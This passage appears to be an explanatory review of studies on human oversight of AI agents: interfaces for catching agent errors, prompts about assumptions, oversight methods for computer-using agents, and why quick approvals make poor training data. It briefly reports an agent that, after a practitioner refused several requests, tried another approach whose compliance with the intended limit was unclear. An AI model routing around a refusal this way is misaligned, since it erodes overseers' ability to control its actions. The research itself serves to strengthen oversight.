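The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. There were so few participants that a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart of that process was the least helpful for finding errors. Showing the evidence for each requirement, such as the page with the ticket prices, therefore seems better than showing a tidy account of the steps.

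Asking people to think about an AI's assumptions may also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those prompted to consider its assumptions judged most accurately, while those asked "what if" questions did no better than people without a prompt.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents. The choice of oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions people saw than on whether they could correct them. Fewer, better-informed requests from the agent may therefore weaken oversight only slightly, particularly if the agent asks before taking actions that nobody can undo.

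A bare refusal is also a poor correction, because it rules out one action without giving the reason. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. An instruction such as "Don't change anything outside this folder" would have covered the next attempt too. When someone stops an agent, the interface could ask them which limit the agent was about to cross, then show how the new plan stays within that limit.

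The same study warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Developers who want to train on approvals should therefore record what the person saw and how long they looked at it. An approval given two seconds after a one-line command appeared is more like missing data than positive feedback. A correction made after the person has seen the changed file is worth keeping, even if it is the only one that day.
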